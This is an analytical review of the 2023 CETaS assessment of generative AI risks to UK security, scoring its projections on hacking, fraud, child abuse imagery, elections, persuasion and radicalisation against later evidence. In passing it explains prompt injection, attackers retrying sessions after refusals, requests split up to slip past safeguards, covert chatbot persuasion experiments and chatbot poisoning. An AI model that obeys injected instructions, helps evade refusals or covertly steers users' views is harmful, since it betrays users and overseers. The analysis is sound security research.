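# The 2023 CETaS assessment of generative AI risks to UK safety and security, and how its projections have fared

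## The report, its method and how its projections can be judged

In December 2023 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute in London, published *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI* (Janjeva, Harris and colleagues, 2023), an assessment of how generative AI would affect the security of the United Kingdom. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a user's request. The report covers hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), elections, terrorism, weapons and carelessness, and estimates in words how much the technology would add to each danger. Three years later there is enough of a record to check those projections, though their wording makes this harder.

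CETaS exists to inform UK security policy. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, opened it in June 2022. The launch notice, techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022), carried an endorsement from Paul Killworth, the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security. The institute's advertisement for a post at the centre in summer 2026 listed former policymakers and practitioners among the staff. The authors therefore wrote for the security community and partly from inside it. This position gave them access and probably also inclined them towards threats that agencies already worked on, although their most distinctive argument went against that tendency.

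Five people wrote the report. Ardi Janjeva, a CETaS research associate, worked on technology-enabled threats and the future of intelligence. Alexander Harris and Sarah Mercer came from the Turing's defence and security programme, which supported the research. Mercer studied groups of interacting AI agents. Alexander Kasprzyk was a mathematician at the University of Nottingham who used machine learning in geometry. Anna Gausen was a doctoral student at Imperial College London working on recommendation algorithms.

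The CETaS researchers began their interviews about half a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022) and a few months after it released the more capable GPT-4 (March 2023). Meta's LLaMA model had also leaked early in 2023, and within a month hobbyists were adapting it on laptops. The UK then hosted the AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI, since 2025 the AI Security Institute) to test the most advanced models. The interviews had finished by then, so the summit probably shaped the recommendations more than the evidence.

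### The technology in 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI model trained on very large amounts of text. It processes text as tokens, fragments about as long as a syllable, and writes by repeatedly estimating which token is likely to come next. Developers first pretrain a model on a broad body of text and then fine-tune it for particular tasks, so one model can draft an email, translate it and write code. Janjeva and colleagues showed how much models had grown by comparing the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in OpenAI's first GPT (110 million in 2018) and GPT-4 (an estimated 1.8 trillion).

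The models of 2023 were fluent but unreliable, and often presented false statements as fact ("hallucinations"). When Google's chatbot Bard did this in its first public demonstration, Google's parent company briefly lost $100 billion in market value. CETaS thought this unreliability hurt defenders more than attackers, because an intelligence agency cannot act on an invented fact, while a criminal loses little if a model writes bad malware.

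An autonomous agent is an AI system, usually built on an LLM, that plans and takes actions with little human intervention. In 2023 the term mostly referred to experimental programs such as AutoGPT, which ran GPT-4 in a loop. On each pass, the model wrote its own next prompt and the program stored the results in a memory, until it had something to return to the user.

The CETaS assessment examined agents in two case studies. The first used llm_osint, a free program that searches the web for a named person, writes follow-up questions based on what it finds and compiles a dossier. It can also write phishing emails, which trick the reader into giving away information. When asked for one addressed to Alan Turing, it produced a courteous letter from an invented Cambridge professor, who wanted Turing's methods against the Enigma cipher and offered as a referee Charles Babbage, who died in 1871.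 The program recovered from bad search results without help, but it gave one actor's Instagram following as between 2.6 and 8.4 million because it missed that the lower figure was several years old.

The second case study was a simulated village whose inhabitants were LLM agents with jobs, schedules and acquaintances. A single agent's day looked plausible, but the simulation became inconsistent over longer runs. One agent was working in the library and eating lunch in the café at once, and small ambiguities in the agents' memories grew as later events built on them. The authors concluded that such systems were better suited to assisting than to directing "in the short to medium term". The two trials are weak evidence about agents in general, because both were small and one was borrowed from an existing project. The authors did not observe the technology at work themselves outside these trials.

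### Fifty interviews and what they can bear

Most of the evidence came from semi-structured interviews and focus groups, which the team held between June and September 2023 with 50 participants from government, academia, industry and civil society ("more than 50" in the executive summary). The interviewers followed a common line of questioning but let participants go further into their own fields. The team chose the first participants for their expertise (purposive sampling) and found others through them (snowball sampling). They then sorted their notes into themes as the themes emerged. The team also reviewed the literature on the technology, its risks and the policy options, and drew on a half-day, invitation-only workshop on LLMs and terrorism in October for the passages on radicalisation.

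This design is good for collecting mechanisms, such as how a fraud might work or where a police force would run short of time, but bad for measuring how common a view is, because people recommend people they know. The report also seldom gives numbers. It says that "many interviewees" considered incidental risks more of a threat than adversaries and lone actors, without a figure. A month later, UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, reported that most of the experts thought unintended harms were getting too little attention, which is a different claim. The report's chapter on risks gives no count for either.

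Anonymity makes the interviewees' claims even harder to weigh. A typical footnote gives only a sector and a date. The report cites an "industry representative" interviewed on 17 July 2023 for the prediction that agents might soon automate fraud, and for the opinions that voice cloning was technically solved and that the worst long-run catastrophes would probably come from accidents. These views could have come from one person or several.

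Janjeva and colleagues acknowledged that their team had no dedicated legal expertise, which restricted their analysis of the legal status of generative AI. This weakens the recommendations more than the projections. For instance, they asked the Home Office to clarify the status of a model trained on CSAM, but a lawyer on the team might have been able to explain the existing law. The interviews are decent evidence of what well-placed people in and around UK security expected in mid-2023, and why. Whether those people were right is a separate question, and agreement among them is weaker evidence that they were than agreement among 50 people who had never met.

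### How the authors sorted the risks

The CETaS report divides risks mainly into malicious risks, where somebody uses generative AI to do harm, and incidental risks, where nobody intends the harm. It takes its three classes of malicious risk from a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on the malicious use of AI.

| Class | What the CETaS authors put in it |
|---|---|
| Digital security | Hacking; fraud and the targeting of victims; CSAM |
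| Physical security | Radicalisation and terrorism; instructions for weapons |
| Political security | Disinformation and election interference; surveillance and authoritarian control of information |
| Incidental risk | Careless use in critical infrastructure, public services and private firms, and by amateurs |

The categories do not always fit neatly. The report places radicalisation under physical security, presumably because it can end in an attack, but radicalisation is largely persuasion, which Brundage and colleagues put under political security. For the incidental class, the report coined the term "improper AI adoption", meaning the acquisition and use of AI systems in inappropriate or misguided ways.

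The CETaS assessment also divided attackers into hostile states, organised non-state groups such as crime gangs, and lone actors. Most interviewees felt there was not yet enough evidence to say whether states or lone actors would pose the greater risk. The assessment leaned slightly towards the view that non-state actors had more to gain, because powerful language models had become much easier for them to access.

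Three views recur throughout the assessment. The first is that generative AI mostly makes existing harms faster, larger and easier to cause, and seldom creates new ones. The second is that practical barriers, such as the need to distribute propaganda or to handle a pathogen in a laboratory, limit how much a chatbot can help someone cause harm. The third is that accidents and careless adoption may matter more than deliberate attacks.

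### Why the projections are hard to score

The report gives no probabilities for its main projections, and dates for hardly any of them. For example, it projects that generative AI "could be a force multiplier for political disinformation" and that chatbots "could alter the radicalisation blueprint". Because these projections only describe what could happen, they would not be false even if it never did.

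The report's reassurances are also hard to test, though less obviously so. The executive summary refers to a human element in radicalisation that "the current generation of generative AI will be unlikely to replicate soon". The corresponding sentence in the full chapter omits "soon". Both sentences refer to the *current* generation, meaning the models of 2023, so on a literal reading nothing that a 2026 model does could count against them. A policymaker would more likely have taken the passage as a testable statement about the next few years.

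According to *Using Inferred Probabilities to Measure the Accuracy of Imprecise Forecasts*, a forecast's accuracy can be measured when the event is defined well enough to settle whether it occurred and the forecaster states their certainty as a number. Most real-world forecasts meet neither condition. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people interpret them differently. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* describes a workshop held by the forecasting company Good Judgment, where participants took "fair chance" to mean anything from 15% to 75%.

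In October 2023, two months before CETaS published, the UK government issued *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* in a format that is easier to check. It had a fixed time horizon and used the intelligence profession's graded vocabulary, in which "unlikely" means roughly 25–35%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95% or more. This scale is meant to prevent a problem close to the one in the CETaS text. The government's guidance for readers of intelligence, *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), warns against sentences of the form "Y might happen" because they imply a judgement without making clear what it is.

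The October assessment made several judgements that can be checked against events. It judged that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. It judged it highly likely that criminal use would make scams, impersonation and other crimes more frequent and more sophisticated, and almost certain that dependence on physical supply chains would remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks. It ranked digital risks as the most likely and most damaging to 2025, with political risks growing to match them. On the central question, it concluded, as CETaS did, that generative AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones.

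Even this document's projections are hard to judge. "By 2025" could mean the start or the end of the year, and elsewhere the document uses "the next 18 months", a period that ended in spring 2025. Its judgement about criminals gives a single likelihood for fraud, ransomware, CSAM, voice cloning and other uses. On synthetic media, it reverts to "could" instead of giving a likelihood.

There were fair reasons not to give numerical probabilities. In 2023 there was little data on malicious use, and a figure of 70% drawn from 50 conversations would have looked more exact than it was. CETaS was mainly telling officials where to look. But officials have to choose which risks to examine, and they can't rank them if each is described only as something that "could" happen.

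### Turning a sentence into a test

One remedy is to have several readers estimate the probability that a vague passage implies. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction* (2018) illustrates this with a made-up intelligence report in which one group's actions "could prompt a violent response". Readers assign a probability to widespread violence in the country, based only on the text. But the resulting number reflects the readers' judgment as much as the writer's. For the CETaS projections, it seems safer to define the projected event precisely without assigning it a probability.

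Take voice cloning, the use of AI to imitate a particular person's voice. Janjeva and colleagues wrote that improvements in it "will potentially open a new threat vector" for fraud. There is no date in that, no place, no scale, and "potentially" undoes most of "will". It is also unclear what "new" means, since criminals were telephoning people and pretending to be relatives long before AI. A testable version might read: *by December 2026, criminals are using cloned voices to defraud people or firms in the UK, often enough that police, banks or regulators treat it as a distinct and recurring method.*

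Evidence for this claim would include official figures on cases or losses that separate voice cloning from ordinary impersonation, and court cases in which prosecutors proved that a clone was used. Experiments in which listeners cannot tell a clone from someone they know would help, but they show only that the fraud is feasible. Evidence against it would include investigations that repeatedly find that supposed clones were ordinary impersonators, or reliable fraud data in which voice cloning remains negligible. Missing data would be weak evidence either way, because a victim may never learn that the voice was artificial and a bank may record the case as ordinary impersonation. Surveys by companies that sell fraud detection are also weaker evidence, as are single striking stories. One interviewee had already complained that much of the evidence reaching the media was anecdotal.

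The same interviewee asked "convincing for who and in what context?" A voice clone that would fail forensic examination might still fool a frightened parent on the telephone. The test should be whether it fools people in that situation, because that is where the fraud happens.

A translation like this is a stricter test than the original wording, because it requires that something did happen when the authors wrote only that it might. Anyone writing in December 2026 also knows roughly how things went and can, even unintentionally, choose the version that makes the authors look wise or foolish. The best way to prevent this is to stay close to their wording and to name the evidence that would count for and against a projection before weighing any of it.

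Four verdicts cover the possible results:

- Borne out: the event happened on roughly the scale that the wording implies or, where the authors expected something not to happen, it did not.
- Partly borne out: the direction was right but the scale, the mechanism or the people involved were not, or only part of a compound projection held.
- Not borne out: good evidence points the other way. An absence of evidence is not enough, unless somebody was looking.
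- Too vague to score: no reasonable translation yields a claim that events up to December 2026 could settle. The authors suggested, for example, that generative AI might help authoritarian governments enforce a single version of history "for future generations", and three years cannot decide that.

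## The view that AI amplifies existing crime: hacking, fraud and child abuse images

Janjeva and colleagues hoped that their first view, that generative AI mostly amplifies existing harms, would dampen "unwarranted hysteria" about unprecedented threats and let officials concentrate on the crimes that AI changed most. Amplification here means that existing crimes become more common but remain the same in kind. Flat crime numbers or attacks of a kind nobody had seen before would count against this view.

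According to this argument, hacking tools and stolen passwords were on sale long before ChatGPT, and many would-be offenders lacked only the knowledge to use them. If an LLM supplies some of that knowledge, more people can commit the crimes that experts already commit. Errors matter little to them, since a criminal whose model fails nine times in ten can keep trying.

One CETaS interviewee described a further constraint on fraudsters, a trade-off between the quality of scams and their quantity. In an invented example, a fraudster can spend a day sending 100,000 copies of a clumsy email, which fools one reader in 50,000, or writing ten well-researched letters, which fool one reader in ten. The emails yield two victims and the letters one, so the fraudster sends the emails. If software can write researched letters as quickly as it copies emails, 100,000 of them will yield 100 victims even if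 they fool only one reader in a thousand. Gains of this kind explain why the authors expected AI to help fraudsters so much. Fraud was also the area where they found "a clear consensus" that AI increased criminals' capability.

A weakness of the amplification view is that almost any crime can be made to fit it, since a theft planned and carried out by a machine is still a theft. For hacking, at least, the CETaS assessment gave a usable standard of novelty: a type of attack that even the best hackers would not have known about. The assessment claimed only that amplification held "in most cases", and it described an exception. In a prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads, so that a banking assistant, for instance, might pay money into the wrong account. This kind of attack was not possible before language models existed.

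### Hacking

The CETaS report projected that LLMs would help less skilled attackers try unfamiliar techniques and refine them step by step into capable attacks. The authors were unsure whether AI would also enable entirely new attacks, and called that possibility the most significant long-term concern for national security.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ that protects the country's computer networks, took a similar view a month later. Its report *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, and that the threat to 2025 would come from better versions of existing techniques. It also estimated the uplift from AI, meaning how much more capable AI would make each kind of attacker, on a scale that rose from "minimal" through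 "moderate" and plain "uplift" to "significant".

| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled criminals and activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Tricking people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
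| Moving through the network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Extracting data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

According to these estimates, AI would help many more amateurs break into a network, mostly by helping them deceive people, but would not help them move from the first machine to the rest of the network.

In a June 2024 CETaS paper, *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*, Mercer and Watson (2024) concluded that generative AI could not by itself create new malicious software (malware) that exploited unknown flaws and evaded the best defences. Models had learnt mostly from ordinary code on the public internet, while the owners of the best exploits, which sold for as much as $7 million, kept them secret. Mercer and Watson also thought that models at the time could not reason well enough to balance stealth against function, as good malware must. They added that new malware had not noticeably increased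 since GPT-4 came out.

That last observation was weaker evidence than it seemed. Mercer and Watson themselves cited figures showing that 75% of the intrusions detected in the previous year had involved no malware. Attackers had often tricked someone into giving up a password or bought access from a broker. If AI mainly helped attackers deceive people, as the NCSC believed, a count of new malware would have missed most of the effect.

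In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC again expected AI to improve existing techniques rather than create new ones. It called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" because skilled people would still have to take part, but warned that technical surprise was likely.

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign that Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes as the first large one "conducted almost entirely by AI". Booz Allen, an American consultancy, uses the paper to urge the United States to speed up its own use of AI for attack and defence, so its more dramatic statements need to be read with some caution. It also says that people still step in at critical decision points, so the campaign is consistent with the NCSC's forecast, though only barely. Espionage is not a new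 crime, so the campaign fits the view that AI amplifies existing crime. But it fits poorly with CETaS's expectation that less skilled people would gain most, because beginners seldom carry out large-scale espionage.

For a long time there was little sign that attacks had increased as models became more capable. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries that includes the UK, warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Software makers then fixed flaws at a record rate, but as of 22 September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). On 3 November Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said there was a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in attacks in the coming months, "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", but because attackers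 could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on an enormous scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences. They ran it on cheap open models, which anyone can download, or on commercial models through illegal resellers. The NCSC officials wrote that the weaknesses exploited were not new and that good practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability either, but were faster, cheaper and more thorough, and could run without a break. The NCSC's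 account closely matches the view that AI amplifies existing crime.

*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also gives good evidence on how much AI errors hinder attackers. It quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, which was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. Loui said that when an older model refused or failed, attackers could start a new session and "try, try again". In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a well-known type of database flaw. However, repeated attempts generate a lot of traffic, which makes these attacks easy to detect.

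There are two reasons for caution about the NCSC's "nothing novel". First, defenders mostly know about the attacks they detect, so a new technique that is hard to detect would be among the last to reach the NCSC's records. The officials themselves warned that future tools might prioritise stealth. Second, threat analysts told Johnson that hackers were increasingly building separate malware for each target, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. Mercer and Watson had looked for roughly this in 2024 and not found it, though it is not a new type of attack.

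It is also unclear how many of the extra attacks are due to AI. Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that some firms blamed AI for bringing them more work than they could take on, while others in the industry disagreed. Security firms have an interest in the answer, and few victims can tell whether a person or a program found the weakness used in the attack.

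The evidence of what laboratories' models can do seems to fit the amplification view less well than the evidence of what criminals have done with AI. AISI tests models on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that represented a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described results on a much harder range, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke through it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

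AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for this test, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get from them. They still overturn much of Mercer and Watson's explanation for the reassurance they gave in 2024. A model that can find its own route through a defended network can evidently plan, and it can do what the NCSC had expected AI not to help amateurs do. The NCSC responded with a post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

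The projection that AI would help less skilled attackers has proved correct, though the effect became plain in the NCSC's reporting only in the autumn of 2026. The CETaS assessment made no testable prediction about wholly new attacks, and whether AI will enable them is still an open question. None of the weaknesses in the NCSC's November statement was new, and a model can break into a defended network without inventing a new type of attack. By December 2026, amplification described hackers' use of AI well but was a less reliable guide to what the best models could do. That gap depends on how long comparable models take to become cheap and freely available.

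### Fraud

CETaS expected generative AI to help fraudsters write more convincing messages, and more of them. The messages would look professional, imitate a particular writing style and respond sensibly to replies, and autonomous agents might soon send them without supervision. Better voice cloning would add to the danger.

*AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime* summarises a March 2025 workshop on AI and crime held by CETaS and a research project called PROBabLE Futures. Participants discussed criminals who impersonated people on video to obtain bank transfers, and romance fraudsters who used multilingual chatbots to manage several victims at once. Some cases involved losses of tens of millions of pounds. The British engineering firm Arup was a victim of video impersonation in 2024. Romance fraud used to take weeks of one person's attention, often in a language the fraudster had to know,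 which limited how many victims one person could deceive. The chatbots are the clearest example of AI removing that limit.

Later in 2025 CETaS published a full study of the subject, *AI and Serious Online Crime* (Burton, 2025). It found that criminals' use of AI was still at an early stage, but that there was widespread evidence of a substantial acceleration, especially in financial crime, phishing, romance scams and CSAM. Criminal groups were using AI to automate their work, increase its volume and exploit people's psychological weaknesses. These findings repeat the 2023 view that AI amplifies existing crime, in almost the same words. Because they come from the same research centre, they are better regarded as an update by people who already held that view than as an independent test of it.

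National statistics can't provide that test, partly because they classify frauds by how the money moved or what story the victim heard, not by what tools the fraudster used. The industry body UK Finance recorded 1.66 million cases of card-not-present fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details to buy something remotely, in the first half of 2025. That was up 22% from 1.36 million a year earlier. The National Crime Agency, which cites these figures in its 2026 assessment, linked the rise to stolen data that criminals buy online. It attributed growing losses from investment fraud partly to online advertisements that reach large numbers of people. AI may well have helped to write the advertisements or steal the data, but the totals don't show whether it did.

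The overall trend in fraud is also inconclusive. Monthly reports rose earlier in 2025, then fell from October and returned to their level at the start of the year. If AI had removed the main constraint on fraud, one might expect a steeper rise. But banks were also improving their defences, and many victims never report a fraud. A flat total could also result from a rise in AI-assisted fraud and a fall in other kinds.

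CETaS itself wanted to close this gap in the data. Its 2025 study called for an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency, which would, among other jobs, collect data on criminal groups from police forces across the country, as Decision Marketing's *Alan Turing Institute calls for new AI Crime Taskforce* reported. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* summed up the study's view that the police lacked the tools for the task. The recommendation would have been less necessary if forces had already been systematically recording when offenders used AI.

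Laboratory tests fill little of this gap. AISI found that most models responded safely to fraud-related requests in the scenarios it tried, though determined users could still get round weaker safeguards or hide their purpose by spreading a request over several messages. The tests covered only text, not cloned voices and faces, which worried the CETaS interviewees most and feature in the costliest cases.

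The projection for fraud is partly borne out. Criminals use AI in the ways that Janjeva and colleagues described, and some have stolen very large sums with it, but it is unknown whether AI has made fraud as a whole much more common in the UK. The narrower projection about cloned voices is also partly borne out. Fraudsters do impersonate people with AI, at great cost to victims, but the best-documented cases involve video and large transfers from firms. Evidence of the phone calls to frightened parents that the interviewees had in mind is much harder to find.

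### Child sexual abuse material

The CETaS assessment called AI-generated child sexual abuse material a "high-risk growth area". Apart from the growth itself, its main concern was the effect on investigations. The police have limited staff and give priority to images of real children, because a child in one of those images may still be in danger. As generated images become more realistic, investigators may spend time searching for a child who does not exist, or dismiss an image of a real child as artificial. A civil society representative asked the researchers how anyone could know "if there's a real child in danger". Offenders also use AI to alter photographs of real children, which blurs the distinction between real and generated images.

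The idea that AI amplifies existing crime fits child sexual abuse material (CSAM) less well than it fits fraud. A more convincing phishing email does the same harm as a less convincing one but succeeds more often. AI-generated CSAM adds to an existing trade, but it also weakens the police assumption that a realistic photograph is evidence of a real event. Interviewees feared that easy access to such images would make abuse seem normal and lead people more quickly to create and share images of real children. The CETaS assessment says that, in the worst case, the public could lose confidence that police and online platforms can deal with the crime at all.

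The evidence consistently bears out the expectation that AI-generated CSAM would grow. Burton named CSAM among the areas where the acceleration in AI-enabled crime was most evident in 2025, and some of the cases at that year's workshop involved thousands of criminal images. The projection about investigations is too vague to score. The authors wrote that the diversion of police time "could have significant implications", but did not say how many hours or missed cases would be significant, and children whom the police fail to identify do not appear in any statistics.

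Interviewees were clear that AI-generated CSAM was itself illegal, but the legal position of the software was less certain. A model is a file of numbers and contains no pictures that a court could examine. CETaS therefore asked the Home Office to address both the model itself and the people who shared it and then made images with it. It compared this with 3D-printed guns. In 2015 New South Wales made it an offence to possess or distribute the digital designs for such weapons, where the earlier law had covered only the physical object.

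British ministers later took the same course and added an offence aimed at the image-generating models themselves to the Crime and Policing legislation. Such an offence lets the police act against someone who holds or supplies a model without first finding the images it produced.

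## The view that practical barriers limit the harm: elections, radicalisation and weapons

A phishing email requires little more than good language, so a model that writes well can do much of a fraudster's work. Janjeva and colleagues contrasted this with biological weapons, where most of the work remains after a chatbot has answered someone's question. Some of their interviewees reasoned similarly about elections and terrorism, because generative AI supplies content and information, which the people behind these harms seldom lacked.

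According to this argument, generative AI adds little harm if it helps only with the easy part of a task. Software that writes a thousand false stories a day is of almost no use to a propagandist who can already write ten but has only enough accounts and followers to put two in front of an audience. The argument doesn't assume that models are weak, so a better model does not refute it. It fails if AI starts to do the hard part as well, or if experts were wrong about which part was hard. The CETaS assessment accepted the argument with reservations, and in all three areas it also described ways in which AI might get round the barrier.

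### Elections

Interviewees mentioned disinformation more often than any other risk. The CETaS assessment warned of campaigns that combined several kinds of fabricated material, such as a video of a speech that a politician never gave, backed by invented press questions and news articles. It also predicted messages tailored to individual voters. It described the last days before a vote as the greatest concern, because fact-checkers might not respond in time. Videos with AI-generated voices of politicians had spread in Slovakia shortly before its election in September 2023.

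Yet the CETaS assessment gave reasons to doubt that AI would transform disinformation. A government interviewee said that it "does not actually help you with the hard parts", meaning the infrastructure needed to distribute material to the right places. Propagandists also tend to repeat a few fixed stories, so they have little use for hundreds of new ones, though AI can produce many variations on the old ones. And those who shut down disinformation campaigns mostly look at how accounts behave and how they are connected, which better writing does not disguise.

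In 2024 CETaS examined whether AI had interfered in elections. In May its researchers reported interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to the news site TechInformed. The IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reported that they confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes (realistic fabricated images, video or audio) during the UK general election in July. Europarabct reports that they found 11 cases in the European Parliament and French elections combined. The researchers concluded that this material had no meaningful effect on any of these results.

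They found much more in the American presidential campaign but still called the volume "relatively moderate", according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024). Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* reported that, overall, they found no conclusive evidence that AI content had directly changed the outcome of any major election that year.

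This evidence is useful because CETaS looked for cases. But CETaS was in effect assessing its own forecast, and a count of viral cases includes only content that many people saw. It would miss a message written for one voter and sent privately, which the 2023 assessment had warned about. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons learned*, described CETaS's proposal to require social media platforms to provide data on harmful disinformation campaigns, which might narrow that gap.

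AI disinformation can also do harm without changing an election result. The researchers saw people who were unsure whether content was authentic, and warned that online harassment might deter candidates from standing again, according to The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024). By late 2025 CETaS was also studying "poisoned" chatbots, the subject of Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025). If someone plants false material where a chatbot will pick it up, the chatbot may repeat it to voters who choose to consult it, which would remove part of the distribution barrier.

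### Persuasion in a conversation and in a country

Since 2023, models have become very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 text conversations. Most of the team worked at Oxford University or AISI. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, typically spent about 14 minutes chatting with a person or a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

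AI moved the ratings 4.6 points further than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters, four of them world champions, had picked the issues and done about eight hours of paid research each. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21p, compared with 7p for professional fundraisers.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and counting only the accurate claims made the prediction worse.

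Everyone in those experiments had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, the second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

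The participants in the experiment already had the chatbot, so distribution was largely not a barrier, and the effect was still tiny. Economic policy presumably seldom comes up when people ask for recipes or help with a letter. Even so, a one-point shift might matter if a single company could move most of an electorate in the same direction. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry, that firms building persuasive models could decide which positions the models argue for.

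*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compares the cost of chatbots with that of ordinary campaigning, taking into account both whether voters receive a message and whether they accept it. In a hypothetical constituency of 100,000 voters, if one in a hundred agrees to talk politics with a party's chatbot, and the conversation changes the vote of one in ten of those, the party gains only 100 votes. The effect also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to 2,782 participants five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. At that rate, about 15 of the 100 votes would be left. Talking to voters just before the poll would avoid this decline, but the party would still have to find people willing to talk, and its rivals can run chatbots too.

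Some evidence counts against this view. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour as well as opinion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study in which conversations with AI before American, Canadian and Polish elections moved voters several times as much as typical political advertisements do. But in these studies, too, researchers had recruited people to talk to a chatbot. Tadepalli concludes that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies, though a campaign that worked through private conversations would be hard to spot.

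The CETaS assessment expressed doubt that AI would upend election interference, and the evidence, mostly from 2024, has borne this out. Its warning that AI "could be a force multiplier" is too vague to judge right or wrong.

### Testing a model, its users and the society around it

Janjeva and colleagues wanted evaluators to cover both persuasion scores and election results, which measure different things. They applied a socio-technical framework by Laura Weidinger and colleagues to elections. The framework tests an AI system together with the people who use it and the society around it.

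| Layer | What evaluators would examine | Examples for elections |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the model can produce | Have it write many versions of one false story, or tailor opposing messages to different groups |
| Human interaction | What happens when people use the model or see its output | Measure whether people spot fakes, whether their opinions shift, and how much a skilled operator improves the result |
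| Wider system | The conditions around the model and its users | Survey trust in the media, and check how easily the public can obtain models without safeguards |

The persuasion experiments and CETaS's election studies have compatible results because the experiments test how people respond to a model, while the election studies examine effects on the wider system. A model could change minds in an experiment but not reach enough voters to affect an election. It could also do very well on capability tests without changing anyone's mind.

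According to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, 85.6% of evaluations looked at model capabilities, 5.3% at human interaction and 9.1% at systemic effects. CETaS had urged the new AISI to prioritise a broader approach covering all three. AISI's Human Influence team has run dozens of studies on human interaction, with more than 80,000 participants over two years, according to the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). It is unclear whether CETaS's advice influenced this work. Systemic effects are much harder to study by experiment, because researchers cannot randomly assign a country's newspapers or its level of trust in them.

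### Radicalisation

The CETaS assessment argued that the need for human trust limits AI's use in radicalisation. It concluded from earlier research and interviews that the process mostly starts with a contact whom the recruit already trusts. Radicalisation also requires empathy and humour, which the assessment considered harder for machines to reproduce. The assessment therefore expected extremists to benefit sooner from using AI to glorify their cause to a willing audience than from using it to talk new people into violence.

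The early examples fitted this. The campaign group Tech Against Terrorism had found AI-generated images in racist and antisemitic channels, a guide to AI image tools for far-right propagandists, and posters from outlets that supported al-Qaeda. A participant in CETaS's October 2023 workshop thought that jihadists would be slow to use AI to produce their messages because authenticity matters to them, while the extreme right cares less about who a message comes from.

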